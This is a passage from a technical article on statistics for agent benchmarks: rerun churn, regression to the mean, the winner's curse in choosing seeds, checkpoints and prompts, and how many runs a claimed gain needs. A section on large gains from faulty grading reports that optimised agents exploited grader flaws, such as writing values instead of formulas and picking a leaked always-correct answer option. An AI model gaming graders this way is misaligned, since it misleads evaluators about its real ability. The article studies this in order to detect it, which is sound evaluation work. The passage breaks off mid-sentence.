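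In *ComponentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate web pages, GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two identical runs, yet 17.3% of the verdicts changed. Because the scores were equal, it must have gained 24 tasks and lost 24, although nothing had been altered. *VeRO* (2026), in which agents try to improve other agents, reports that one optimised agent's score stayed the same despite 6 new passes and 6 regressions among 89 tasks. A plain rerun would produce as many changes on average if the mean p(1 − p) were 0.067, where p is a task's chance of passing, and the estimates for coding agents on SWE-bench Pro ranged from 0.06 to 0.10.

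The excess over the baseline has a simple meaning. If agents A and B pass a task with probabilities p_A and p_B, their verdicts differ with probability p_A(1 − p_B) + p_B(1 − p_A). Rearranging this gives

churn between A and B = average of A's and B's own rerun churn + mean of (p_A − p_B)².

A real change in a task's success probability adds to the last term whether it is an increase or a decrease, because the change is squared. If swapping the agents changes no more verdicts than rerunning them, the success probabilities have hardly changed on any task.

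Liu and Han made this comparison by both rerunning agents and swapping their parts. On 45 of the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a rerun changed a median of 13% of verdicts. Replacing the scaffold but keeping the model also changed 13%, while replacing the model but keeping the scaffold changed 26%. The excess of about 0.12 over a rerun implies that a new model typically changes a task's success probability by about 35 percentage points. This figure is rough because the medians come from different sets of pairs.

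They also checked whether each scaffold had tasks it reliably won. In 12 cases across six pairs of scaffolds, the two scaffolds got different verdicts on the same task in both the first and second runs. The same scaffold won both times in 5 of these cases, and the winner changed in 7. When models were swapped instead, the same model won both times in 10 of 15 cases. That leans towards real differences, but it is weak evidence on its own (p = 0.30).

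Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim of moved failures in *Beneath the Surface*. Using 97 banking tasks from τ³-Bench and 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, they examined 16 agents that automatic procedures had improved by rewriting the scaffold. They ran each improved agent and each starting agent eight times on each task, and counted a task as covered if at least one trial passed. All 16 improved agents gained coverage of some tasks and lost coverage of others, and the researchers conclude that such procedures redistribute success.

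Eight more runs of the starting agent would also cover some new tasks and lose some old ones. A task with a 0.1 chance of success per trial fails all eight trials 43% of the time, so it has a 25% chance of appearing as a gain and the same chance of appearing as a loss. If each starting agent's success probabilities follow a beta distribution that matches its published average score and coverage, a rerun would lose about 7 of the banking tasks and 3 of the Terminal-Bench tasks. Over 16 comparisons, reruns would lose about 78 tasks and gain about 78, while the improved agents lost 79 and gained 106.

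The number of losses is therefore about what rerunning an unchanged agent would produce. An agent that had improved on every task would lose fewer than that, so some of the 79 losses may still be real, but the count alone isn't evidence that anything broke. The extra gains look more substantial, and nearly all of them came from two of the four procedures on the banking tasks. Wang and colleagues compared the first four runs with the last four, and some of the average changes on the banking tasks switched direction.

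### Separating real changes from churn

Repeated trials make it possible to measure the real changes directly. With K trials per task for each agent, the observed difference in pass rate on a task contains run noise with a variance of (p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)) / K. Subtracting its average from the variance of the observed differences leaves the variance of the real ones:

variance of real changes = variance of observed differences − mean run noise.

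For an agent with c passes in K trials, the estimate of p(1 − p) is again c(K − c) / (K(K − 1)).

A new agent can move failures between tasks without changing the average. For example, on a benchmark of 500 tasks, it might raise p from 0.3 to 0.8 on 50 tasks and lower it from 0.8 to 0.3 on another 50. Both agents have an even chance on each of 146 other tasks, always pass 47 and always fail 207. Each has a pass@1 of 35% and a mean p(1 − p) of 0.11. Their pass^k, pass@k and outcome consistency are also the same at every k, because the new agent has the same success probabilities as the old one, only on different tasks.

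One run of each agent would on average show 67 or 68 tasks gained and as many lost, compared with 55 each way for a rerun of the same agent. The total of 135 changed verdicts is 25 above the rerun baseline of 110, but such totals vary by about 8 between pairs of runs, and the baseline also has to be measured. Running eight trials per task with each agent makes the comparison clearer. The observed differences then have a variance of 0.0775, of which run noise accounts for (0.11 + 0.11)/8 = 0.0275. The remaining 0.05 equals the variance from real changes, since 100 of the 500 tasks changed by 0.5, and 0.5² × 100/500 = 0.05.

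Another way to find it, which needs no noise formula, is to split each agent's eight trials into two halves, calculate the per-task differences in each half, and correlate the two sets. Run noise is independent between the halves, so only real changes should produce a correlation. In this example, the differences in each half have a variance of 0.05 + 0.22/4 = 0.105 and a covariance between halves of 0.05, so the correlation is 0.48. For an unchanged agent, the correlation would average zero and rarely exceed 0.13.

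Another permutation test pools the 16 trials for each task, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of eight, and recalculates the variance of the per-task differences each time. If the observed variance is larger than nearly all of those from the random splits, the agents differ on at least some tasks, even when the average difference is zero. The test that randomly flips the sign of each task's difference can't show this.

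The evidence that some tasks changed is much stronger than the evidence that any particular task did. If the team lists every task where the two agents differ by at least four passes out of eight, the list would include about 60 of the 100 changed tasks, but also about 11 of the 146 tasks on which both agents have an even chance of passing. Any other lasting difference between the two batches of trials would also look like a change in the agent. If the old agent ran in March and the new one in April, a web page that disappeared in between would look just like a broken skill, so the two agents' trials should alternate.

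### Regression to the mean

Many teams improve an agent by collecting the tasks it failed, changing something and rerunning those tasks. The agent will now pass some of them even if the change did nothing. The failed tasks include both hard ones and easier ones on which the agent was unlucky, and the bad luck doesn't carry over to the next trial. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

If p is spread uniformly between 0 and 1, half of all first trials fail. The share of tasks that fail and then pass is the mean of (1 − p)p, which is 1/6. Dividing 1/6 by 1/2 shows that a third of the failed tasks will pass on a retry with nothing changed. The general formula is

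share of failures that pass on a retry = mean of p(1 − p) / (1 − pass@1).

For the agent at 35% with a mean p(1 − p) of 0.11, that is 0.11/0.65, or 17%. The agent would appear to repair 55 of its 325 failures. In the same rerun, it would fail 55 of the 175 tasks it passed before, so 31% of those tasks would appear to have broken.

More trials weaken the effect without removing it. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a task that has failed eight times in a row still has an average success probability of 1/10. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports a much lower rate for a small coding agent. The original agent never solved 83 of 128 tasks in eight runs. Two modified versions attempted those tasks 664 more times and succeeded 10 times, on 7 different tasks. That is a success rate of 1.5%, so most of the 83 tasks were beyond the model. The paper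 doesn't attribute the 7 solved tasks to the modifications, because a few rarely solved tasks would have produced the same result without any modification.

Jarmak describes a comparison of two configurations on five tasks, scored on a continuous scale. One configuration led by 0.054 on average. Its 0.300 lead on a single task accounted for more than all of that average lead, and came from one unusually low score. After three further trials of every task, the average lead was 0.0035, and both configurations scored exactly 0.800 on that task every time.

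The same problem affects attempts to explain why agents gained or lost tasks. Wang and colleagues picked the tasks with the largest changes in passes and compared a failed trial by one agent with a successful trial by the other. They found plausible differences, such as an agent that stopped before finishing the work. But a single agent with mixed results on a task also has a failed and a successful trial to compare, so such a comparison explains why one trial failed but not why one agent fails more often than the other.

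The remedy is to classify tasks with one set of trials and measure the change with another. If the old agent has eight trials per task, four can be used to identify the unreliable tasks. The other four give a fair baseline on those tasks because they played no part in the selection, and the new agent needs to beat that baseline in its own trials. If the tasks' true pass rates are spread uniformly and one trial is used for classification, the tasks that failed it would have a pass rate of about 33% in both the old agent's remaining trials and an unchanged new agent's trials, so the comparison would not show a false repair.

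Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, applied the same principle to questions instead of trials. A preliminary test of a retrained model covered seven kinds of misaligned behaviour. The overall score didn't change, but the scores for two kinds seemed to. Because Kaplan had chosen those two after seeing the results, he wrote new questions for both and reported only what the new questions showed. His method also compares two samples from an unchanged model, so any apparent change between them is noise.

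### Repeated trials of computer-use agents

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues combined repeated trials with paired tests to study what makes agents unreliable. They used 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. Each agent attempted each task three times in each condition. For McNemar's test, they counted a task as solved only if all three trials passed. They used the Wilcoxon test to compare the number of passes per task.

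The first experiment tested whether removing randomness makes agents reliable. It ran three smaller models at temperature 0 on a server whose results don't depend on batch size. In another condition, the agent also wrote a plan once, from the instruction and the first screenshot, and followed it in every trial. Each cell shows pass^1 and pass^3 in percent, followed by the net number of tasks the agent gained or lost under the "all three passed" rule. Bold marks results that are significant at the 5% level in McNemar's test.

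| Condition | Qwen3-VL-8B | OpenCUA | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 32.9 / 22.2 | 22.6 / 12.5 | 25.3 / 15.2 |
| Deterministic | 29.3 / 16.6 (**−20**) | 25.9 / 18.0 (**+20**) | 29.0 / 20.5 (**+19**) |
| Deterministic, fixed plan | 31.3 / 21.9 (−1) | 26.2 / 18.8 (**+23**) | 26.4 / 16.9 (**+14**) |

Deterministic decoding, which should make a model repeat itself, made two models more consistent and the third less so. The chance that a success is followed by two more (pass^3 divided by pass^1) rose from 55% to 69% for OpenCUA and from 60% to 71% for UI-TARS, but fell from 67% to 57% for Qwen.

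The remaining experiments used three stronger models. The last two rows of the next table start from the clarified instructions, so their net counts are relative to the "Clarified instructions" row. All other net counts are relative to the first row.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 57.6 / 45.4 | 70.2 / 61.2 | 50.8 / 35.7 |
| Changed desktop | 56.1 / 41.6 (−10) | 67.5 / 55.7 (**−20**) | 51.6 / 35.5 (−1) |
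| Clarified instructions | 68.1 / 57.6 (**+48**) | 73.1 / 67.3 (**+22**) | 55.5 / 38.2 (+9) |
| Retries, told only of failure | 64.5 / 55.7 (**+41**) | 73.2 / 66.8 (**+20**) | 62.3 / 49.6 (**+50**) |
| Retries with feedback | 73.0 / 63.2 (**+68**) | 77.4 / 70.6 (**+34**) | 72.7 / 63.4 (**+100**) |
| Clarified, first plan | 71.0 / 61.8 (+15) | 71.3 / 63.2 (**−15**) | 56.7 / 43.5 (**+19**) |
| Clarified, refined plan | 72.5 / 65.1 (**+27**) | 73.0 / 66.2 (−4) | 56.3 / 42.4 (+15) |

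Some of the published net counts don't match the scores. UI-TARS's pass^3 with a fixed plan rose by 1.7 points, which is 6 tasks, but the published net count is 14. GPT-5's counts in the second to fifth rows are each about 4 higher than its scores imply. The large effects remain even if the counts are off by this much.

For the changed desktop, the researchers altered details such as the wallpaper, cursor size, dock position and time zone. They reused each agent's first ordinary trial in this condition and added two trials on altered desktops. Because only two of the three trials differed between conditions, the table understates the effect. Claude lost 0.080 passes per task over those two trials, a fall of 4 points per trial, compared with the 2.7 points in the table.

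Clarifying the instructions had a larger effect. An original instruction such as "Make Times New Roman the default Font" leaves open whether the user means this document or all future ones. GPT-5 rewrote each instruction with access to the program that grades the task, and people corrected 25 rewrites that had made the task impossible (20) or trivial (5). Some of the gain came from repairing faulty tests. One task asked for five addresses, but its grader accepted exactly three. The agents went from no passes to three out of three once the instruction also asked for three, although the original instruction would have better served a user who wanted five.

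The retry conditions allowed up to five further attempts within a trial after the grader had reported a failure. Agents in real use rarely have such a grader, so the gains from retries resemble gains in pass@k more than gains in reliability. Comparing the two kinds of retry is more informative because both allowed the same number of attempts. Feedback from a simulated user added a net 27 tasks for GPT-5, 14 for Claude and 50 for Kimi. However, that feedback could be very specific, and in one case it included the exact system setting that the grader would check and the value it should have.

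In the last experiment, a model compared an agent's successful and failed trials of a task and wrote a plan for the next three trials, then refined the plan after those. GPT-5 improved both times. Claude got worse with the first plan, possibly because it often solves tasks by writing code, and the model comparing the trials had trouble seeing the code's effects. Each plan was based on earlier trials of the same task and the grader's verdicts on them, so the gains are weak evidence that an agent would improve on new tasks.

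### What "all passed" leaves out

McNemar's test and the Wilcoxon test disagreed about significance in 6 of the study's 24 comparisons. Clarified instructions gave Kimi about 51 more successful trials out of 1,083, which was significant, but only 9 more tasks with three passes, which wasn't. Kimi's first plan showed the opposite pattern, adding about 13 successful trials and a net 19 tasks with three passes. Each task that newly reaches three passes needs at least one more success, so the agent must have lost successes on other tasks. Chance could explain much of that exchange, but a table with only the net count of fully solved tasks would not have shown it.

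Counting a task as passed only when all three trials pass discards information. An improvement from zero passes to two gets no credit, while an improvement from two to three gets as much as one from zero to three. The rule also adds noise to tasks that an agent usually passes. At p = 0.8, all three trials pass with probability 0.51, so the verdict on a fairly reliable task changes in about half of reruns. The rule still suits users who need success every time, but the number of passes per task is usually a better measure for detecting change.

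When a task counts as solved only if all three trials pass, the number of tasks expected to switch by chance in each direction is N × the mean of p³(1 − p³), where N is the number of tasks and p is each task's chance of success on a single trial. To estimate this for GPT-5, we can fit a beta distribution for p to its pass^1 and pass^3 on the original tasks. The fitted distribution probably describes the agent well, because it also comes close to the reported pass^10 of about 36% and pass@10 of about 78%. It predicts that repeating the three trials would gain about 23 tasks and lose about 23, with a standard deviation of nearly 7 tasks in the net change. GPT-5's gain of 48 tasks from clarified instructions is therefore much larger than chance would be expected to produce. Its loss of 10 on changed desktops is only about 1.5 standard deviations, so chance could explain it.

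That loss was not significant, but this doesn't mean that nothing regressed. The study's version of McNemar's test leaves out the subtraction of 1, so a net loss of 10 gives a statistic of 100/(G + L), where G is the number of tasks gained and L the number lost. For the statistic to fall below the 5% threshold of 3.84, at least 28 tasks must have changed status, so GPT-5 lost at least 19 fully solved tasks and gained at least 9. Most of these changes may be churn, and the net count can't show which losses, if any, happened because the desktop looked different. The 95% interval for the net change runs from a loss of about 23 tasks to a gain of 3, and a loss of 23 would be more than 6% of the benchmark.

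When a test finds no change, Kaplan recommends stating how large a change it could have missed. Liu and Han do this for pairs of scaffolds by reporting whether the whole 90% interval for the difference lies within 2, 3 or 5 points of zero. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2, which rules out an average difference of 2 points. However, losses on some tasks may cancel gains on others, and an interval around the average cannot show this.

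## How does choosing the best run or version turn luck into a gain?

The calculations so far assume that a published score is a fair sample of what the agent can do. But developers often train with several random seeds, save checkpoints (copies of the model at different points in training), try many prompts, and publish whichever version scored highest. Each score depends on both the agent's quality and luck, so the highest one usually reflects more good luck than the rest.

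Suppose the scores from ten runs of one unchanged agent have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about what Bjarnason and colleagues measured on SWE-bench Verified. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best run will typically beat the agent's average by about 2.3 points (1.54 × 1.5).

| Runs to choose from | Best run above average, in standard deviations | In points, at 1.5 |
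|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 |
| 31 | 2.06 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.8 |

Most of the bias comes from the first few runs. If a team compares the best of ten runs of a new agent with a single run of an equally good old one, the new agent will score higher 10 times in 11, because each of the 11 runs is equally likely to have the highest score.

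Real versions also differ in quality, and then picking the highest score does some good. Let τ be the standard deviation of true quality among the versions, σ the run noise and κ the multiplier in the table's middle column. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt a result from animal breeding, which in its simplest form is

lead of the best version in measured score = κ × √(τ² + σ²)

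real share of that lead = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Suppose a team compares ten versions whose true quality has a standard deviation of τ = 1 point, and run-to-run noise adds a standard deviation of σ = 1.5 points to their scores. The winner's expected lead over the average version is 2.8 points, of which 0.9 are real and 1.9 are luck. The team should deploy the winner but shouldn't publish its winning score, because that score probably overstates the version's quality. Statisticians call this overstatement the winner's curse.

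Keeping a change only if it raises the score has the same effect, even with a single candidate. If the old and new agents' scores each vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 2.1. A change that lowers the average score by 2.1 points will then appear to help about one time in six, and in those cases the apparent gain will average 1.1 points.

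### Seeds, checkpoints, prompts and stopping times

When the runs are agents trained from different seeds, much of the best one's lead can be real. If τ is 3 points, the best of ten trained agents leads by 5.2 points, of which 4.1 are real. That agent is worth having, but its lead is no evidence for the training method. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compares three nearly identical training runs, whose scores on its main benchmarks ranged from 20.2% to 21.8%, and recommends publishing averages instead of the best of many evaluations. A single seed can also make a method look worse than it is. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for agents, the researchers first took one seed's score of close to 0 out of 14 as a limit on what training could achieve, but more seeds showed that it was an unlucky draw from a distribution with a much higher mean.

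Reporting the best checkpoint from a training run can also turn luck into a gain. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) reports the peak over 31 checkpoints on 128 test tasks from ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, and averages this peak over three seeds. If run noise were 2 points and the last ten checkpoints were equally good, each peak would be about 3.1 points too high. Averaging three peaks would narrow the error bar but would not reduce this bias. For its question-answering benchmarks, the paper avoids the problem by using periodic tests only to choose a checkpoint, then evaluating that checkpoint separately.

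*Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) reports both the best checkpoint's score and an average over ten consecutive checkpoints. The average is much safer to rely on, but it still involves some selection. If the last checkpoint in the window scores more than 2% below the mean of the other nine, the researchers move the window back by one, which tends to exclude an unlucky final score but keep a lucky one.

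Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how much of a checkpoint's lead carries over to other questions. Across 75 completed training runs, they picked the checkpoint that scored highest on one half of the test questions. It beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half but by only 0.05 points on the other. The models answered without random sampling, so the lost gain came mainly from the choice of questions rather than run noise, and repeating the same questions would not have revealed the problem.

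Prompts and scaffolds go through many more rounds of selection when a program rewrites them automatically. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), three accepted scaffolds scored 31.6%, 32.7% and 32.3% when the procedure chose them, but 28.2%, 28.8% and 30.5% on fresh tests. A lucky score can also block later progress. In another series, one accepted version had scored so far above its true level that the procedure rejected the next eight candidates, all of which were within noise of that version.

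Hu and Tang had small language models rewrite their own instructions, scored each rewrite on a fixed set of questions and kept it if the score rose. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 unseen questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. The scores that GEPA, a widely used program for improving prompts, uses for selection were also inflated. On a task of sorting bank customers' queries, with 16 validation questions, the gain measured by those scores was 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2.

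Choosing when to stop a run can also turn luck into an apparent gain. Agents in *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering problems, can submit several versions of their work, and the last one counts. The researchers compared the final version with earlier snapshots in 576 attempts. The best snapshot in hindsight beat the final one by 0.028 on the hidden score, but about half of that lead was due to grading noise on one of the two tasks. Picking the snapshot with the best visible score changed the hidden score by −0.0008, indistinguishable from zero.

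Testers can also stop when the results happen to favor one agent. Suppose two agents are equally good, and a tester checks for a significant difference at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of trials, stopping as soon as one appears. The tester will report a difference about 19% of the time.

### Seven methods for improving an agent around a frozen model

In the largest study of these effects in agents, Zeng and colleagues tested seven methods that improve an agent without changing its model. In most of them, a language model proposes a new prompt, a set of written instructions (a "skill"), or a change to the scaffold, and the method keeps proposals that score higher. Their Resolution Hypothesis is that better proposals exist, but such methods stall because the scores are too noisy to identify them.

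The study used six models, from GPT-5.4 nano to Kimi-K3, and four benchmarks: ALFWorld, SpreadsheetBench, OfficeQA (questions about US Treasury documents) and Terminal-Bench 2.1. Because of cost, some combinations used fewer models. The researchers repeated each method 8 or 16 times from scratch and tested each resulting agent 8 or 16 times. This produced 1,030 independent repetitions and more than 2.1 million test trajectories.

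Run noise was between 1.0 and 3.7 points on the first three benchmarks and reached 4.5 on Terminal-Bench. Training variance had a standard deviation of 0 to 12.3 points. For a method repeated once and tested once, the two together gave a typical standard deviation of 1.7 to 4.1 points, depending on the benchmark. In nine papers on such methods, the proposed method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. None of the 171 comparisons included an estimate of variance.

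Zeng and colleagues then simulated an ordinary results table by drawing one repetition and one test for each of four text-rewriting methods. The table below shows how often the resulting ranking agreed with the averages over all the data.

| Benchmark | Best method on top | All four in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 73% | 24% |
| SpreadsheetBench | 67% | 33% |
| OfficeQA | 51% | 29% |
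| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 33% | 8% |
| Random guess | 25% | 4% |

The averages are also uncertain. On Terminal-Bench with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GEPA averaged 73.5% and another method, Trace2Skill, averaged 72.7%, with standard errors of roughly 0.7 and 0.5 points. The figure for Terminal-Bench is therefore low partly because no method was clearly the best.

### Better candidates and blind selection

To check that better proposals exist, the researchers had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write 100 skills based on ten Terminal-Bench tasks, and tried each skill 16 times on each of ten other tasks. The agent passed 49.2% of trials with a random skill, and an estimated 61.8% with the best skill for each task. Picking the best of 100 would produce an apparent gain even if all the skills were equal. The researchers simulated that case and got 58.4%, which leaves a real advantage of 3.4 points.

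They also point to one skill that reached 57.5% over all ten tasks, 8.3 points above the average. This is weaker evidence, because the best of 100 identical skills would beat the average by about 7.7 points through run noise alone. That estimate assumes the mean of p(1 − p) was 0.15, a plausible value for tasks of this difficulty, which gives run noise of 3.1 points for the 160 trials each skill had.

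The selection experiment used another 100 skills and 11 tasks. Choosing by score, based on one trial per skill and task, picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time, plus or minus 1.9 points. The remaining trials were used to measure true quality. The rules from GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite, which used two trials, picked the better skill 48.6% of the time. Language models that read the full trajectory without the outcome did so 45% to 49% of the time. Skills that made the agent worse were 30.5% of the pool and 62.1% of those accepted by score, although the second figure has an uncertainty of 43 points.

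A result near 50% is roughly what to expect from one trial. If one skill has a 60% success probability and another 50%, a single trial of each, with a coin toss for ties, picks the better one 55% of the time. Real procedures average over a set of validation tasks and should do slightly better. The study's validation set for Terminal-Bench had 18 tasks, so run noise of 4 points on the 53 test tasks corresponds to about 7 points on the validation set. With that much noise, a candidate that is really 3 points better would score higher about 62% of the time. The experiment supports the claim that common testing budgets are too small, but it doesn't imply that scores are uninformative.

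Errors of this size add up over several rounds. Zeng and colleagues took every version that GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite had produced in eight repetitions with each of two models, and retested it on the same 18 validation tasks with eight trials per task instead of one. Scores had risen by 6.9 to 9.0 points during optimization, but on retesting the change was between +0.4 and −3.2 points. Luck alone would produce about as large a rise as the one seen during optimization. SkillOpt-Lite compares the starting agent with three successive candidates, and with run noise of 7 points, the best of four equally good agents would on average appear 7 points better than the first. The repetitions all started from the same agent, but by the last round their true quality differed, with a standard deviation of 2 to 5 points.

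### Large gains from faulty grading

Some published gains, at 10 to 40 points, are far too large to be luck. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest ones on twelve benchmarks with three models. For each benchmark, they searched the improved prompts and skills for the instruction most likely to explain the gain, then added only that instruction, usually a single sentence, to the original agent. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark with a gain above 3 points, the added instruction recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

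On SpreadsheetBench, the grader read cells without recalculating formulas, so it treated every formula as an empty cell. GPT-5.4 nano scored 33.5% originally and 64.6% with the improved instructions. A sentence telling it to write computed values instead of formulas brought it to 62.5%. On LiveMathematicianBench, 85 of 177 multiple-choice questions have an option stating that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proven. This option is right every time it appears, so an agent can answer these questions without doing any mathematics.

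One sentence can also produce a real improvement. PUPA tests whether an agent protects personal details when it sends requests to outside services. The sentence used there told the agent to leave those details out, which the benchmark is supposed to reward. Repairing the graders gave stronger evidence that gains came from grading flaws. The median gain fell from 17.6 to 0.8 points when the researchers recalculated the formulas, accepted correct answers in any wording, or removed the leaked option.

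A score gain can therefore exceed the noise without the agent having improved. The agent that avoids formulas would outscore its predecessor in every fresh run, with any seed, and on new tasks with the same grader. Statistical tests can only show that the score has changed. To find out why, someone has to read the trajectories and check the grader.

Some gains survived. GEPA kept 5.5 to 7.6 points on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, because it had improved the search for relevant articles. On ALFWorld, two methods that rewrite the scaffold gained 16 to 32 points with two of the models, largely because the original agent remembered only its last two steps. Such large effects are easy to find even with noisy scores. For example, all eight repetitions of SkillOpt-Lite with GPT-5.4 nano discovered the formula trick when it was worth about 30 points, but only 2 of 12 agents kept it under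 the repaired grader, where it was worth about 6.

The study's main limitation is that it never updated a model's weights. Reinforcement learning makes many small adjustments based on batches of trials instead of accepting or rejecting whole versions, so noise may partly average out during training. The results of the selection experiments might therefore not apply to reinforcement learning, though developers who train models still choose between checkpoints and seeds. The evidence about selection also comes only from Terminal-Bench, where one model both wrote and used the skills. The retesting covered two methods and two models.

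### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to discard the scores used to choose the winner and test it again. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), which describes a research agent for aerospace control problems, reruns the top few configurations on new seeds and reports the new averages. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, five new runs each of the chosen agent and the old one give a standard error of 0.9 points for the difference between them on the benchmark's tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, those ten runs take 5,000 trials. If the team then picks the highest of several new averages, the winner's curse returns, though it is smaller.

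Fresh trials on the same tasks correct only for run-to-run noise. The chosen version may also happen to suit those tasks, and correcting for that requires tasks that weren't used to choose it. In Hu and Tang's loops with 16 questions, scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions increased the amount of testing by a tenth and removed the average bias. Individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, which is as large as a typical gain.

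Running more trials before each choice can improve the agent as well as the estimate of its performance. When Zeng and colleagues ran SkillOpt-Lite with 16 trials per validation task instead of one, the average final test score rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, but each validation test required 16 times as many runs.

Fixing the number of runs in advance prevents testers from stopping at a lucky moment. But the team then has to finish runs after the answer is obvious and can't simply add more when the result is borderline. Hu and Tang planned four repetitions of one experiment, added four more after seeing the results, and therefore labelled the combined p-values exploratory.

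Other tests remain valid however often the tester checks the results. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) uses one to decide whether to keep a change. As in McNemar's test, only tasks where one agent passes and the other fails count. The test starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets half of the current stake on the new agent on each of these tasks. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. If the new agent is no better, the bets are at best fair and the expected stake never rises above 1, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The test accepts the change once the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins.

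Shawn tried this on small models, mostly with school mathematics problems, while a separate language model proposed edits to their prompts. When no real improvement was available, keeping every change that raised the score meant accepting 13 to 21 changes per loop, and 72% to 100% of them didn't help on separate questions. PACE accepted fewer than one per loop. When Shawn planted one large improvement, PACE found it every time and used about 18% fewer evaluations. An ordinary paired test of fixed size did equally well there, so PACE's main advantage is that it can stop early.

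PACE has lower power as a result. In the earlier example of 30 tasks gained and 14 lost, where McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.023, the stake would end at 1.5³⁰ × 0.5¹⁴ = 11.7. PACE would therefore reject the change unless a lucky task order had taken the stake past 20 earlier. Betting half the stake also makes small gains almost impossible to detect, because the stake tends to shrink unless the new agent wins more than 63% of the changed verdicts. On 500 tasks with about 110 changed verdicts, a real gain of 3 points means winning only about 57% of them. Betting about 13% of the stake would work better there, but reaching 20 would typically take about 330 changed verdicts, or about three runs of each agent.

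The 5% limit also applies to each decision, not to the whole loop, so a loop that tests 200 useless changes could accept ten. *SGM* (2025) and *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) divide one error budget among all the tests. Another problem is that later candidates depend on earlier results from the same tasks. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tell the proposing model only whether each candidate was accepted, and set a threshold strict enough to cover every possible history of such decisions. They tested this on programs that classify types of forest cover, using 2,000 evaluation examples. Taking the best of up to eight candidates whenever it raised the score led to 75 false improvements among about 390 accepted changes. Their method accepted about 96 changes, none of them false, and ended with almost the same accuracy.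 For agents, though, 2,000 tasks would be expensive. With 500 tasks and 22% of verdicts changing, the smallest gain the method can reliably detect is, by their formula, about 8 points in the first round and more in later rounds.

Stricter rules for accepting a new version don't necessarily produce better agents. In their main comparisons, which they fixed in advance, Hu and Tang found that none of the stricter rules reliably beat keeping whichever version scored higher. Requiring a significant McNemar test lost 7 and 12 points of real improvement in two settings with 16 questions, because it rejected good changes along with bad ones.

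## How many runs does a claimed gain need?

A strict acceptance test makes a team less likely to accept a gain that was due to luck, but it also rejects real improvements, as McNemar's test did in Hu and Tang's loops. More trials reduce both errors, and a team can calculate in advance how many it needs. The calculation uses the significance level and the power of the test. The significance level, usually set at 5%, is the chance that the test reports a difference between two equally good agents. Power, usually set at 80%, is the chance that it detects a real difference of a stated size. At 80% power, the test misses one in five real gains of that size.

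The team also has to state the size of the gain it wants to detect. Jarmak recommends the smallest gain that would change a decision, such as whether to pay for a more expensive agent. Calculating power afterwards from the observed gain is circular, because the calculated power rises with that gain and so mostly repeats the p-value.

### Two agents on the same tasks

Suppose two agents each complete n runs over the same tasks, and each agent's score has a standard deviation of σ from run to run. The difference between their average scores then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). At the 5% level, the test reports a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the observed gap to do so 80% of the time, the true gap Δ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.80 in total. Solving for n gives

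n = 2 × 2.80² × σ² / Δ² = 15.7 × σ² / Δ².

Detecting a gain half as large therefore takes four times as many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues applied the formula to the lowest, median and highest standard deviations they measured on SWE-bench Verified. The table shows how many runs each agent needs.

| Gain to detect | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
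| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the median noise, detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 runs per agent, or 9,000 trials in all, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36,000 trials. Bjarnason and colleagues used about 3,500 GPU hours to run 40,000 trials on models they served themselves. At that rate, detection would take roughly 800 GPU hours for the 2-point gain and 3,200 for the 1-point gain. Stricter standards require more runs per agent for the 2-point gain, with 14 at a significance level of 1%, or 15 at a significance level of 5% and a power of 95%.

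With one run of each agent and σ = 1.5, the test detects a real 2-point gain only 16% of the time. The observed gap must exceed 4.2 points to count as significant, so the significant gains average about 5.3 points, more than twice the true gain.

The table assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. Scores from eleven of the twelve configurations passed a test of normality, but a test on ten runs is unlikely to detect a departure. The formula also assumes that both agents have the same σ and that the team knows it. A team that estimates σ from the same runs needs 10 runs instead of 9 to detect a difference of 2 points. Such a team can't use the table's entries of 1, because it can't estimate σ from a single score.

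Results on individual tasks provide a better estimate of σ. Run noise is √(mean of p(1 − p) / N), so the number of trials each agent needs on each of N tasks is

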